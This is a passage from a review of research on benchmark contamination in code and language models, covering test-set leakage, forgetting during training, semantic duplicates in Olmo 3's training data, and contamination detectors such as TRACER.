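They used three fine-tuning techniques. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that modify their effect. Prefix tuning also freezes the model and trains only a short series of vectors placed before the input to each layer. The table gives the leaky version's average lead in points over ten runs. Translation and summarisation (writing a function's documentation) are scored with BLEU, and code search is scored by how near the top of the results the right function appears.

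| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, CodeTrans | 0.14 | 0.96 | 11.25 |
| Summarisation, Python-150 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Summarisation, TL-CodeSum | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Code search, Python-150 | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

The lead was statistically significant on every task with LoRA and prefix tuning, but only on TL-CodeSum and code search with full fine-tuning. Hernández López and colleagues attribute this to full fine-tuning changing the model more, which can overwrite what it memorised in pre-training, while the lighter techniques mostly preserve it. TL-CodeSum is a partial exception, since the lead there was largest with full fine-tuning, but the scores also varied more from run to run.

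Most of these leads are small, and they apply only to the overlapping part of each test set. In TL-CodeSum, that part is 13.6% of the test set, so a lead of 1.25 points raises the overall score by about 0.2 points. The lead of 11.25 points on CodeTrans applies to 22.4% of the test set and raises the overall score by about 2.5 points.

The CodeTrans result is puzzling because both versions were pre-trained only on Java and Python, so the leaky version's pre-training data included the Java methods in the test but none of the C# answers. One possible explanation is that its 29,000 extra functions also included matches with the training portion of each fine-tuning dataset, which may have made it better at this kind of code in general. The table cannot separate such an advantage from memorization of the test items, because it covers only items that were in the leaky version's pre-training data.

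In a further experiment on code search, Hernández López and colleagues froze between one and eleven of the model's twelve layers during fine-tuning and compared its scores on seen and unseen test items. Each additional frozen layer lowered the leaky version's score by 0.25 points on seen items and 0.41 on unseen ones. The non-leaky version's score fell by almost the same amount on both groups, 0.37 and 0.38 points. The seen items were therefore not simply more robust to freezing, and the leaky version's smaller drop on them is more likely due to memorization.

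They then looked for the same pattern in three public models that had been pre-trained on CodeSearchNet. In all three, the gap between seen and unseen items grew as they froze more layers, with rank correlations of 0.91 for UniXcoder, 0.80 for GraphCodeBERT and 0.67 for CodeBERT. In their own non-leaky model, the correlation was 0.16 and not significant.

Some individual answers also look memorised. In one case, the leaky model's description of a Java method matched the original almost word for word, including a sentence about what subclasses should do, which could not be inferred from the code. In other cases, the model described a method incorrectly even though it had been pre-trained on the method and its documentation.

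The experiment exaggerates some conditions of real pre-training. The overlapping functions made up more than a fifth of the leaky model's training data, and the model trained on them 20 times. Hernández López and colleagues also distinguish the types of model used from decoder-only models such as StarCoder, which predict text one token at a time. They recommend removing overlapping items from the test set, which works only if the researcher can search the pre-training data.

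### Fine-tuning on more data

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested whether exposure to test data still has an effect after a large amount of fine-tuning. They pre-trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on functions from CodeSearchNet, with and without added test data. In different versions, they added only the inputs, only the answers, both separately, or both as matching pairs. They then fine-tuned the models for translation, code generation and summarisation, with up to 100,000 examples per task.

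After this fine-tuning, none of the four kinds of exposure made a significant difference, even when the model had seen each question with its answer. When Yang and colleagues skipped fine-tuning or used only a small amount, the exposed GPT-2 scored higher. Without fine-tuning, it scored 14% to 85% higher in code generation on one measure of similarity to the reference code. These gains are relative, and a small model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the task probably starts from a low score.

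This agrees with most of what Hernández López and colleagues found for full fine-tuning, where the leads were small and two of the four were not significant. It also suggests that exposure matters more today, since many people run a large model as is or fine-tune it lightly.

Yang and colleagues could not retrain large models, so they took test items from the published training data of LLaMA and StarCoder and compared the models' scores on these items with their scores on altered versions absent from that data. Scores on the originals were 6 to 22% higher for code generation and 7 to 18% higher for summarisation, but only when the question and answer had appeared together in the training data. This estimate depends on the altered items being no harder than the originals. The scores also measure similarity to a reference, so they do not show how many more programs would pass their tests.

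If the same holds for bug fixing, a web page containing both an issue and its patch would raise a model's score more than the same two texts on separate pages. But the leaky model in the CodeTrans result gained 11 points without having seen any answers, so the pairing may not matter as much as this suggests.

### Copies, model size and forgetting

The most detailed experiments on the amount of exposure use ordinary text or mathematics. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pre-trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile. They added the input texts of four English benchmarks to one version of the training data, and the texts, questions and correct answers to another. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the average F1 was 9.1 without additions, 9.8 with the texts, and 11.5 with the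 questions and answers as well. Adding answers helped more than adding inputs alone, as in the experiments on code, though a sentiment test showed the opposite.

As the number of copies increased, scores on most of the benchmarks rose at first, then began to fall at around ten copies. With 20 copies, some scores were below those of the model trained without any copies. These models were very weak, with accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU below the 25% expected from guessing, so larger models may not show the same decline.

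Jiang and colleagues also tested a common contamination check, which divides the benchmark into "clean" and "dirty" items by n-gram overlap and compares the scores. Their exposed model scored about the same on both groups, although it had trained on every item. The reported overlap percentages are identical for the exposed and unexposed models, so the split evidently did not count the added copies. Such a comparison can show no difference simply because the overlap search missed the exposure.

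Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven English multiple-choice benchmarks at random points in the pre-training data and kept 10,000 questions out. They varied the number of copies of the inserted questions, the size of the model and the amount of training data. The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after the model whose developers recommended it. The table gives the percentages of questions answered correctly.

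| Parameters | Never added | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When models of different sizes trained on the same seven billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest and 20 for the largest.

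More training data, by contrast, reduced the advantage from overlap. With twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage, but with 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the advantage was no longer statistically detectable. Many recent models are trained on a lot of data for their size. For example, OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount.

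Models forget benchmark questions they saw early in training. Bordt and colleagues inserted all the copies of the questions early, then continued training on new text. After a further five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, they found no difference in accuracy, even for questions with 144 copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with a similar design and reports that the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after the same amount of further training. Heavy repetition can therefore have a lasting effect, even if it no longer changes accuracy much.

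Forgetting also depends on the text a model trains on afterward. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text, some of the effect of the copied questions remained. Copied questions also had a larger effect when they were spread evenly through training than when they were concentrated at the beginning or the end.

The researchers also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B. They resumed its training from an intermediate checkpoint and inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks into the training data. Accuracy on the benchmarks rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The difference was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks, and a gain of about two points remained on the other two.

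Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With learning rate γ and weight decay λ, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ. The share of an earlier update that remains after T steps is therefore

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

With a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.1, each training step keeps 99.999% of the earlier updates, so about 5% of an update remains after 300,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot the questions faster than this. Bordt and colleagues applied this calculation to the settings of much larger models and estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

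These estimates are rough, because an early update also affects every later one. They do not apply to data from the end of training, whose effect has had little time to decay.

### Answers the model has to write

Answering a multiple-choice question takes much less memorization than reproducing a solution, and most code benchmarks require the model to write a solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, studied written answers using MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. They pre-trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test set.

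With ten copies or fewer, the models solved barely more problems than models trained with none, and the score rose sharply only at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level they tested. The models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems, though models this small probably could not have learned much competition mathematics anyway.

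Training on a single copy led most of the models to assign higher probability to the reference solutions, but it had little effect on the number of correct answers.

Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones, especially at a high sampling temperature, which makes each generated token more random. With 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40. If code behaves similarly, a model would recall a three-line HumanEval solution more easily than a 30-line SWE-bench patch. But today's models are thousands of times larger, and the experiments with multiple-choice questions suggest that larger models need fewer copies.

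### Exposure that returns after fine-tuning

A benchmark score can return to normal while the model still retains something from the test items. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested this on code and mathematics. They took Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and continued pre-training them on 25 billion tokens. In one version, the first two billion tokens included five copies of the test sets of MBPP and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

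Scores jumped when training reached the copies, more on MBPP than on GSM8K, and then fell back. After about 23 billion tokens of other data, the exposed and unexposed models scored almost the same. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the benchmarks' separate training problems, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce worked solutions. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones, for example those that pass tests.

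With either method, the exposed models moved ahead again, usually by two to four points. The lead appeared only on the benchmarks the models had seen after supervised fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning also produced a smaller lead on HumanEval and on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as a sign that reinforcement learning turned some of the exposure into more general ability.

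The evidence is weaker for code than for mathematics. MBPP has only 500 test problems, so by the researchers' formula, a difference between two scores near 50% has a margin of error of about six points. A lead of two to four points is within that margin. The formula treats the two scores as independent, and comparing the models problem by problem might give a narrower margin, but the formula also leaves out variation between training runs. The results for code cover only the larger models because the smaller ones gave unstable scores.

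The amount of fine-tuning may explain why this differs from Yang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning removed the effect of exposure. They used up to 100,000 examples, while MBPP has fewer than 500 problems outside its test set. A little fine-tuning may teach the model the expected format and make it easier to use what it has memorized, while a lot may overwrite that material.

The number of copies also matters. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on separate MATH training problems, the test solutions became more probable for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of them and less probable for those that had seen more. The heavily exposed models had more memorised text to lose, so fine-tuning could lower their benchmark scores even while making them better at new problems.

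A base model's score is therefore a poor check for exposure to test items. A researcher could find nothing unusual in the base model, fine-tune it on clean data, and still get a higher score because the model saw test items in pre-training.

### Comparing methods on one base model

Researchers often care more about which of two training methods works better than about the exact scores. A common argument is that these comparisons are still valid when training data is undisclosed, as long as both methods start from the same base model. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) applies this argument to its own experiments on Qwen models, whose pre-training data is not public, and argues that any earlier exposure affects the clean and contaminated runs alike.

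The earlier formula shows what this assumes. Let methods A and B solve unseen items at rates u_A and u_B, and seen items at rates m_A and m_B. The difference between their scores is

(1 − c) × (u_A − u_B) + c × (m_A − m_B)

The share c is the same for both methods because they start from the same model. If both solve all the seen items, the second term is zero, and the better method still scores higher, but by less. With half the items seen, a true difference of ten points would appear as five, which might be too small to detect on a small benchmark.

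The comparison is misleading if one method makes better use of what the base model has memorized. Suppose two methods do equally well on test items that were not in the training data, but on items that were, one solves 95% and the other 70%. If a fifth of the test items were in the training data, the first method scores five points higher overall.

Results from Hernández López and colleagues show how exposure can distort a comparison of fine-tuning methods on code. On the overlapping part of CodeTrans, full fine-tuning beat prefix tuning by 28.6 points when the base model was non-leaky, but by only 17.5 when it was leaky. Prefix tuning preserved more of the benefit of exposure and so looked better than it should have. Full fine-tuning still came first, LoRA second and prefix tuning third on all four tasks, with either base model. But on the two summarisation tasks, LoRA led prefix tuning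 by only 0.5 to 1.0 points, while exposure added 0.75 to 1.2 points to each method's score. Exposure helped prefix tuning slightly more and narrowed the gap, from 0.96 to 0.63 points on Python-150. Two methods that close could change places if exposure helped one much more than the other.

Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models in mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced such gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, but the same rewards gave Llama 3.1 little benefit or made it worse. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Neither model completed any problems word for word on a newer benchmark.

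Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved the Qwen model's performance on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made it worse. They conclude that the random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. Every run started from the same weights and so had the same prior exposure to the benchmark, but benchmark scores still showed an improvement that did not carry over to new problems.

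Contamination may not account for the whole gain. Part of it came from the model adapting to the prompt format, since the untrained model already scored much higher without the standard chat template. Long arithmetic expressions are also very different from competition problems, so a method could help with one and not the other for reasons unrelated to memorization. Wu and colleagues say their results rule out the explanation that Qwen is simply better at mathematics, but new competition-style problems would have been a stronger test.

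Starting two methods from the same base model also doesn't give them equal exposure to the benchmark if one method adds more. Its fine-tuning data might contain reworded test problems, or solutions by another model that had trained on the benchmark.

A comparison on one base model is most credible when the methods change the model by similar amounts, use the same fine-tuning data, and produce results that differ by more than exposure to the benchmark could plausibly explain. Wu and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison on uncontaminated problems and, where possible, on other families of models. A second family helps only if its exposure is different, but two models with undisclosed training data may have learned from the same public repositories.

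## Rewritten and equivalent problems that text matching misses

A developer can remove every training document that shares a run of tokens with a benchmark problem and still train a model on the same problem in other words, or on its solution in another programming language. These are called semantic duplicates, or Type 4 clones when both items are solutions. Researchers have measured how common such duplicates are and how much they can raise a score, but disagree about which ones should count as contamination.

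### Training on rephrased test problems

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed how much a model can gain from training on test problems that an n-gram filter misses. They had a strong language model, such as GPT-4, rewrite each problem. For code, it changed the names, style and implementation but kept the behaviour. If an overlap check still matched the new version to the original, the model rewrote it again. They also translated the HumanEval solutions into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java, then fine-tuned two sizes of CodeLlama on the results. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt.

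| Fine-tuning data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval itself | 100 | 100 |
| Rephrased in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| Translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Translated into five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

Training on the rephrased problems lifted a 13-billion-parameter model well above GPT-4, which scored 67.0 at the time. Even the C translations, which share almost no text with the Python originals, added about 12 points. The effect was similar outside code, where Llama 2 13B went from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM8K.

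Schaeffer and colleagues found the reverse in mathematics, where models that had memorised the exact problems failed on reworded ones. But those models were far smaller and had memorised one fixed text instead of learning from a variation of it.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues is a worst case, because the models trained on a version of every test problem, and in the MMLU runs they went through the data 16 times. The researchers also held out no problems, so one cannot tell from the scores whether the models recalled particular solutions or became better at this kind of problem.

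To find such duplicates, they combined an embedding search with a judge model and tested this detector on 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs from HumanEval. A 10-gram search found none of the rephrased problems. Embeddings alone reached an F1 of 0.90 to 0.94 on the Python versions but only 0.44 to 0.77 on the C versions. The full detector reached 0.995 on Python and 0.974 on C. Random pairs are easy to tell apart, so this test shows little about harder cases.

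The detector also found rephrased HumanEval problems in public training sets. Of HumanEval's 164 problems, it matched 31 in a 4-gigabyte sample of the Stack, 26 in a sample of StarCoder's training data and 14 in a sample of RedPajama, another open corpus. Riddell and colleagues also found 31 in the Stack, but they used a different method and searched a much larger part of it, so the two groups may not have found the same problems.

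Another 21 matches came from CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model. One of the matching exercises asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. HumanEval's solution is a single line that calls Python's built-in `sum`, while CodeAlpaca's is a loop with a running total. The model may have reproduced a problem from its training data, or it may have generated a very common exercise independently.

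### Searching Olmo 3's training data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Ari Spiesberger, Juan Vazquez and colleagues (February 2026, revised November 2026), reports the largest search so far for semantic duplicates. They call training on these duplicates "soft contamination". They searched Olmo 3's training data because the Allen Institute for AI publishes it.

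1. They computed embeddings for a 1% sample of the pre-training data and for all the data used to turn the base model into Olmo 3 Instruct, which includes two million prompts with answers.
2. For each test problem, they took candidates from the 0.1% of training texts with the most similar embeddings, choosing either the closest 100 or a random 100.
3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones it accepted.

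They found at least one duplicate for every problem in the MBPP test set (a cleaned version with 257 problems) and for 76% of 468 Codeforces problems. When the judge looked only at the closest candidate, the shares fell to 90% for MBPP and 28% for Codeforces. *Soft contamination*, an earlier draft on co-author Gavin Leech's website, reports that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

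Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against their own labels, with ten verdicts on each pair. Its most common error was missing a training problem that was a more general version of the test problem, which it did in 16.5% of verdicts on MBPP and 30.4% on Codeforces. It accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs and none of the unrelated Codeforces pairs. They conclude that their figures are too low.

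This reasoning holds for the number of duplicates but not necessarily for the share of problems with at least one. With 100 candidates per problem and a false-match rate of 4.5%, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.955^100, or 99%, so nearly every MBPP problem would appear to have a duplicate even if none did. False matches at that rate don't explain the MBPP result, because the closest candidate alone was a duplicate for 90% of the problems, and about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates.

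The Codeforces figure is less certain. The judge made no false matches on 46 related or unrelated pairs, but that is too few to rule out a 1% error rate, which would give 63% of problems a false match. The second check by Gemini 3 Pro probably removed many of these errors, but exactly how many is unclear.

The figures also depend on a broad definition of overlap. For Codeforces, a pair passed the final check if the training problem gave significant algorithmic insight into a major part of the test problem. A language model sorted 2,350 of the accepted pairs by how the two problems were related.

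| Relation of the training problem to the test problem | MBPP | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 2.2% | 15.3% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 19.3% | 9.9% |
| Another programming language | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Another human language | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Complementary problem, same logic | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| More general problem | 22.6% | 8.0% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 42.9% | 63.2% |

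The last row contains the most pairs on both benchmarks. In one example, the MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any substring of a binary string. The training problem is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each zero as 1 and each one as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but seeing this is arguably the hard part of the MBPP problem. The percentages are shares of pairs, so they do not show how many test problems would still have a duplicate under a stricter definition.

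A duplicate may also come with an incorrect solution. One Codeforces problem describes a game in which Alice tries to eat as many cakes as possible and Bob tries to stop her. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contains a shorter description of the same game, but the accompanying program chooses Bob's moves to maximise Alice's total. Training on this example exposes the model to the problem and teaches it a wrong solution.

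### What developers' filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues point out that standard decontamination methods miss semantic duplicates because the duplicates are worded too differently from the test problem. They surveyed how developers describe their own filters to see which methods developers use.

| Model | Disclosed method |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Shared runs of 13 tokens |
| GPT-4 | Shared substrings |
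| Qwen | Shared runs of 13 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Shared runs of 13 tokens |
| Llama 3 | Exact matches |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Shared runs of 10 tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 | Shared n-grams and an unspecified semantic method |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact matches, shared substrings and runs of 20 tokens |
| Olmo 3 | Shared runs of 13 tokens, then further checks on the matches |

Almost all of these methods compare text. Olmo 3's further checks cannot find a duplicate that the first step misses. The survey does not include Nemotron 3.5, whose developers used embeddings and a judge model, so at least one developer is now known to use them.

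Exact copies can also remain in training data if nobody runs a text filter on the right data. The search found verbatim copies of about half of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The model's ZebraLogic score, which the Allen Institute reports, rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think direct training on the puzzles is the likely cause.

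### Fine-tuning on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half of a benchmark's problems, then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark from a similar field. If the model only recalls solutions, its score should improve only on the seen half. If its scores improve on both halves but not on the control, they call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model has become better at the benchmark but not at the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

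They used three benchmarks. From MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, they used only the 250 murder mysteries. A program generated these long stories from logical outlines, so writing a new story from an old outline produces a semantic duplicate. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 paraphrased the problems and wrote alternative solutions, which had to pass the original tests. The table gives accuracy in percent. The controls are True Detective (another set of mysteries), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HumanEval.

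| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories from the same outlines | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR, similar texts from the training data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
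| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP, similar texts from the training data | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The results differed across the three benchmarks. On MuSR, both halves gained about 20 points and the control did not change, which is the clearest case of shallow generalisation. It made no difference whether the model had seen a duplicate of a given mystery, so the gain did not come from recalling answers. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered the score.

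On MBPP, the only code benchmark of the three, training on exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, which looks like memorisation. Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points. It also raised HumanEval scores by nearly 12 points, so the improvement was not shallow generalisation. The gain from semantic duplicates on the unseen half is weak evidence on its own, because it is only about one and a half times its standard error if the two scores are treated as independent.

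The earlier draft, *soft contamination*, suggests that the benefit of training on the duplicates carried over to HumanEval because they were varied enough to require some generalisation. The duplicates may also have been better teaching material than the originals, since Claude Opus 4.5 was instructed to explain every line of code in a comment above it. Both benchmarks also contain many elementary exercises, so a duplicate of an MBPP problem may sometimes be close to a HumanEval problem.

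The quality of the worked solutions also mattered on MuSR. The model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, and it scored four to five points higher when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.5 rather than GPT-4.1 mini. The gain may therefore have come partly from learning how to reason through a mystery.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Half a benchmark is unusually concentrated training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at a rate based on their search. About 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates were duplicates, and the candidates came from the closest 0.1% of the data. Multiplying these percentages gives 0.04%, or four duplicates of each test problem per 10,000 training examples.

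They applied this rate to MuSR, which has no duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. They wrote four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries and put these 500 texts into a set of 10,000 examples. A second set contained four exact copies of each mystery instead, and a third contained neither duplicates nor copies. They then trained three base models on each set for ten epochs (passes through the data). The table gives accuracy in percent after the tenth epoch.

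| Model and test half | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The earlier draft reported 13 to 19 points, so citations should use the November figures. Exact copies raised accuracy more than semantic duplicates did on the seen half, but not on the unseen half. A filter that removes only exact copies would therefore leave much of the gain on unseen problems in place.

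The result for Olmo 3 is the least convincing. After five epochs, semantic duplicates had made no difference on the unseen half. Part of the later gap arose because the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Compared with 57.4%, the gain is only five points. The Qwen3.5 result is stronger because its lead on unseen mysteries was already 12.6 points after five epochs.

The duplication rate is also open to question because it comes from elementary Python exercises, which people write constantly. Nobody has shown that any reasoning benchmark has duplicates at that rate. If it held for all 257 MBPP problems, about a tenth of the training examples would duplicate some MBPP problem, unless many matched several problems at once. The natural rate for MuSR was zero in the data searched. The experiment shows what would happen if a reasoning benchmark were as widely duplicated as MBPP.

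### Degrees of overlap

A yes-or-no label puts a paraphrase of a test problem in the same class as a different problem with the same algorithm. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) instead sorts pairs of problems into four categories. Two problems are functionally identical if their solutions are interchangeable, for example if both ask for the largest number in a list but are worded differently. They are nearly identical if one is a minor variant of the other, for example if it also asks for the largest number's position. They have shared logic if their aims differ but the same core method solves both. All other pairs are unrelated.

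The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The paper's example of shared logic is a pair of problems that both require finding the longest string in a list, but only one has a rule for breaking ties. The pair could easily be classed as minor variants.

TRACER, the detector that Di and colleagues built, works in four steps.

1. A language model rewrites every problem description in a standard format.
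2. Embeddings sort the pairs. Those with a similarity of at least 0.9 count as identical, and those at or below 0.6 count as unrelated.
3. A language model assigns the remaining pairs to one of the four categories.
4. A language model identifies trivial tasks, such as computing an average, and the program leaves out any pair that contains one.

They tested it on 540 pairs from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems) and three fine-tuning sets, including CodeAlpaca. Two people labelled each pair, and found 29 identical, 108 nearly identical, 128 with shared logic and 275 unrelated. All the pairs had fairly similar embeddings to begin with, so these numbers do not estimate how common contamination is in the fine-tuning sets.

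With GPT-5 as the language model, F1 averaged 0.91 over the four categories. It was 0.96 for identical pairs and 0.95 for unrelated ones, but 0.85 and 0.84 for the two categories in between. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, averaged 0.72. Di and colleagues examined 59 errors and found that about half came from failing to recognise the method two problems shared, and over a third from confusing neighbouring categories.

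Other detectors give only a yes or no, so for comparison they merged the first three categories into one.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Riddell and colleagues' similarity scores | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Word matching | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Yang and colleagues' detector | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The two tests measure different things, which may explain why the detector's scores were near-perfect in 2023 but its recall in the last row is only 0.17, even with GPT-5 as its judge. It found about 45 of the 265 related pairs, only 29 of which were identical. The detector is designed to find rephrased problems, so it would be expected to reject most of the pairs that merely had a method in common. Much of the difference between the two detectors may therefore come from their definitions of contamination.

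Without the step that rewrites the descriptions, TRACER's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Sorting by embeddings hardly affected accuracy but cut the cost of the GPT-5 calls from about $1,636 to $129. TRACER compares problem descriptions, which suits fine-tuning data made of instructions and answers. Most code in a pre-training corpus has no problem description, and Di and colleagues did not test TRACER on such data.

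### Where contamination ends and learning begins

Spiesberger and colleagues illustrate semantic duplicates with MBPP problem 297, which asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that `[1, [2, 3]]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`. The MBPP solution keeps a stack of lists it still has to open. A function in Olmo 3's training data does the same thing by calling itself on each inner list. Simplified versions of the two look like this:

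```python
# With a stack, as in MBPP
def flatten(items):
    stack, flat = [items], []
    while stack:
        x = stack.pop()
        if isinstance(x, list):
            stack.extend(x)
        else:
            flat.append(x)
    return flat[::-1]

# With recursion, as in the training data
def flatten(items):
    flat = []
    for x in items:
        if isinstance(x, list):
            flat.extend(flatten(x))
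        else:
            flat.append(x)
    return flat
```

Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and programmers also need it in real work. The person who wrote the recursive version probably never saw MBPP, and the earlier draft, *soft contamination*, acknowledges that duplicates can arise independently. A model that learns to flatten lists from such code learns much as a student does. If all of MBPP has duplicates, removing them would take a good deal of elementary Python out of the training data.

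Di and colleagues accept this argument for trivial tasks, so TRACER leaves them out. Excluding them removed 18.6% of the pairs that TRACER would otherwise have flagged, and without this step the F1 was only 0.74. The improvement partly reflects agreement between the program and the people who labelled the pairs about what is trivial. The paper's own example of an identical pair, finding the largest number in a list, would presumably count as trivial, which shows how hard the line is to draw.

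Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates of MuSR problems improved scores only on MuSR, while training on similar texts that were not duplicates had almost no effect. Ordinary learning material should also improve related skills, so these results suggest that a higher MuSR score after training on duplicates is poor evidence of better reasoning, wherever the duplicates came from.

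The answer is least convincing for elementary code, where the objection is strongest, because training on MBPP duplicates did improve a related skill, as measured by HumanEval. The controls for the other two benchmarks are also poor. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on True Detective, so a small improvement in reasoning might not show up there, and ARC-Challenge has little in common with logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues concede that an unchanged control score is only weak evidence.

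The comparison with similar texts is also unfair, because Olmo 3 had already trained on the data those texts came from, while the duplicates came with new solutions from a stronger model. A fairer comparison would train the model on new problems on the same topics, with solutions from the same stronger model.

The equal gains on both halves of MuSR can also support either side. The training data contained no duplicates of the mysteries in the unseen half, so the model improved on them by training on other mysteries of the same type. Whether that is a flaw depends on what people take the score to mean. The score accurately measures how well the model solves MuSR mysteries, but it is too high as a measure of reasoning in general.

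Some researchers argue that developers should train on every common task, since users benefit even if the model's generalisation is shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues reply that developers should then state openly that their benchmarks no longer test new problems. Allamanis similarly argues that the right test set depends on how people will use the tool. A programmer who wants to flatten a list isn't harmed if the model has seen that task many times, but someone who uses an MBPP score to predict performance on unfamiliar problems is likely to be misled.

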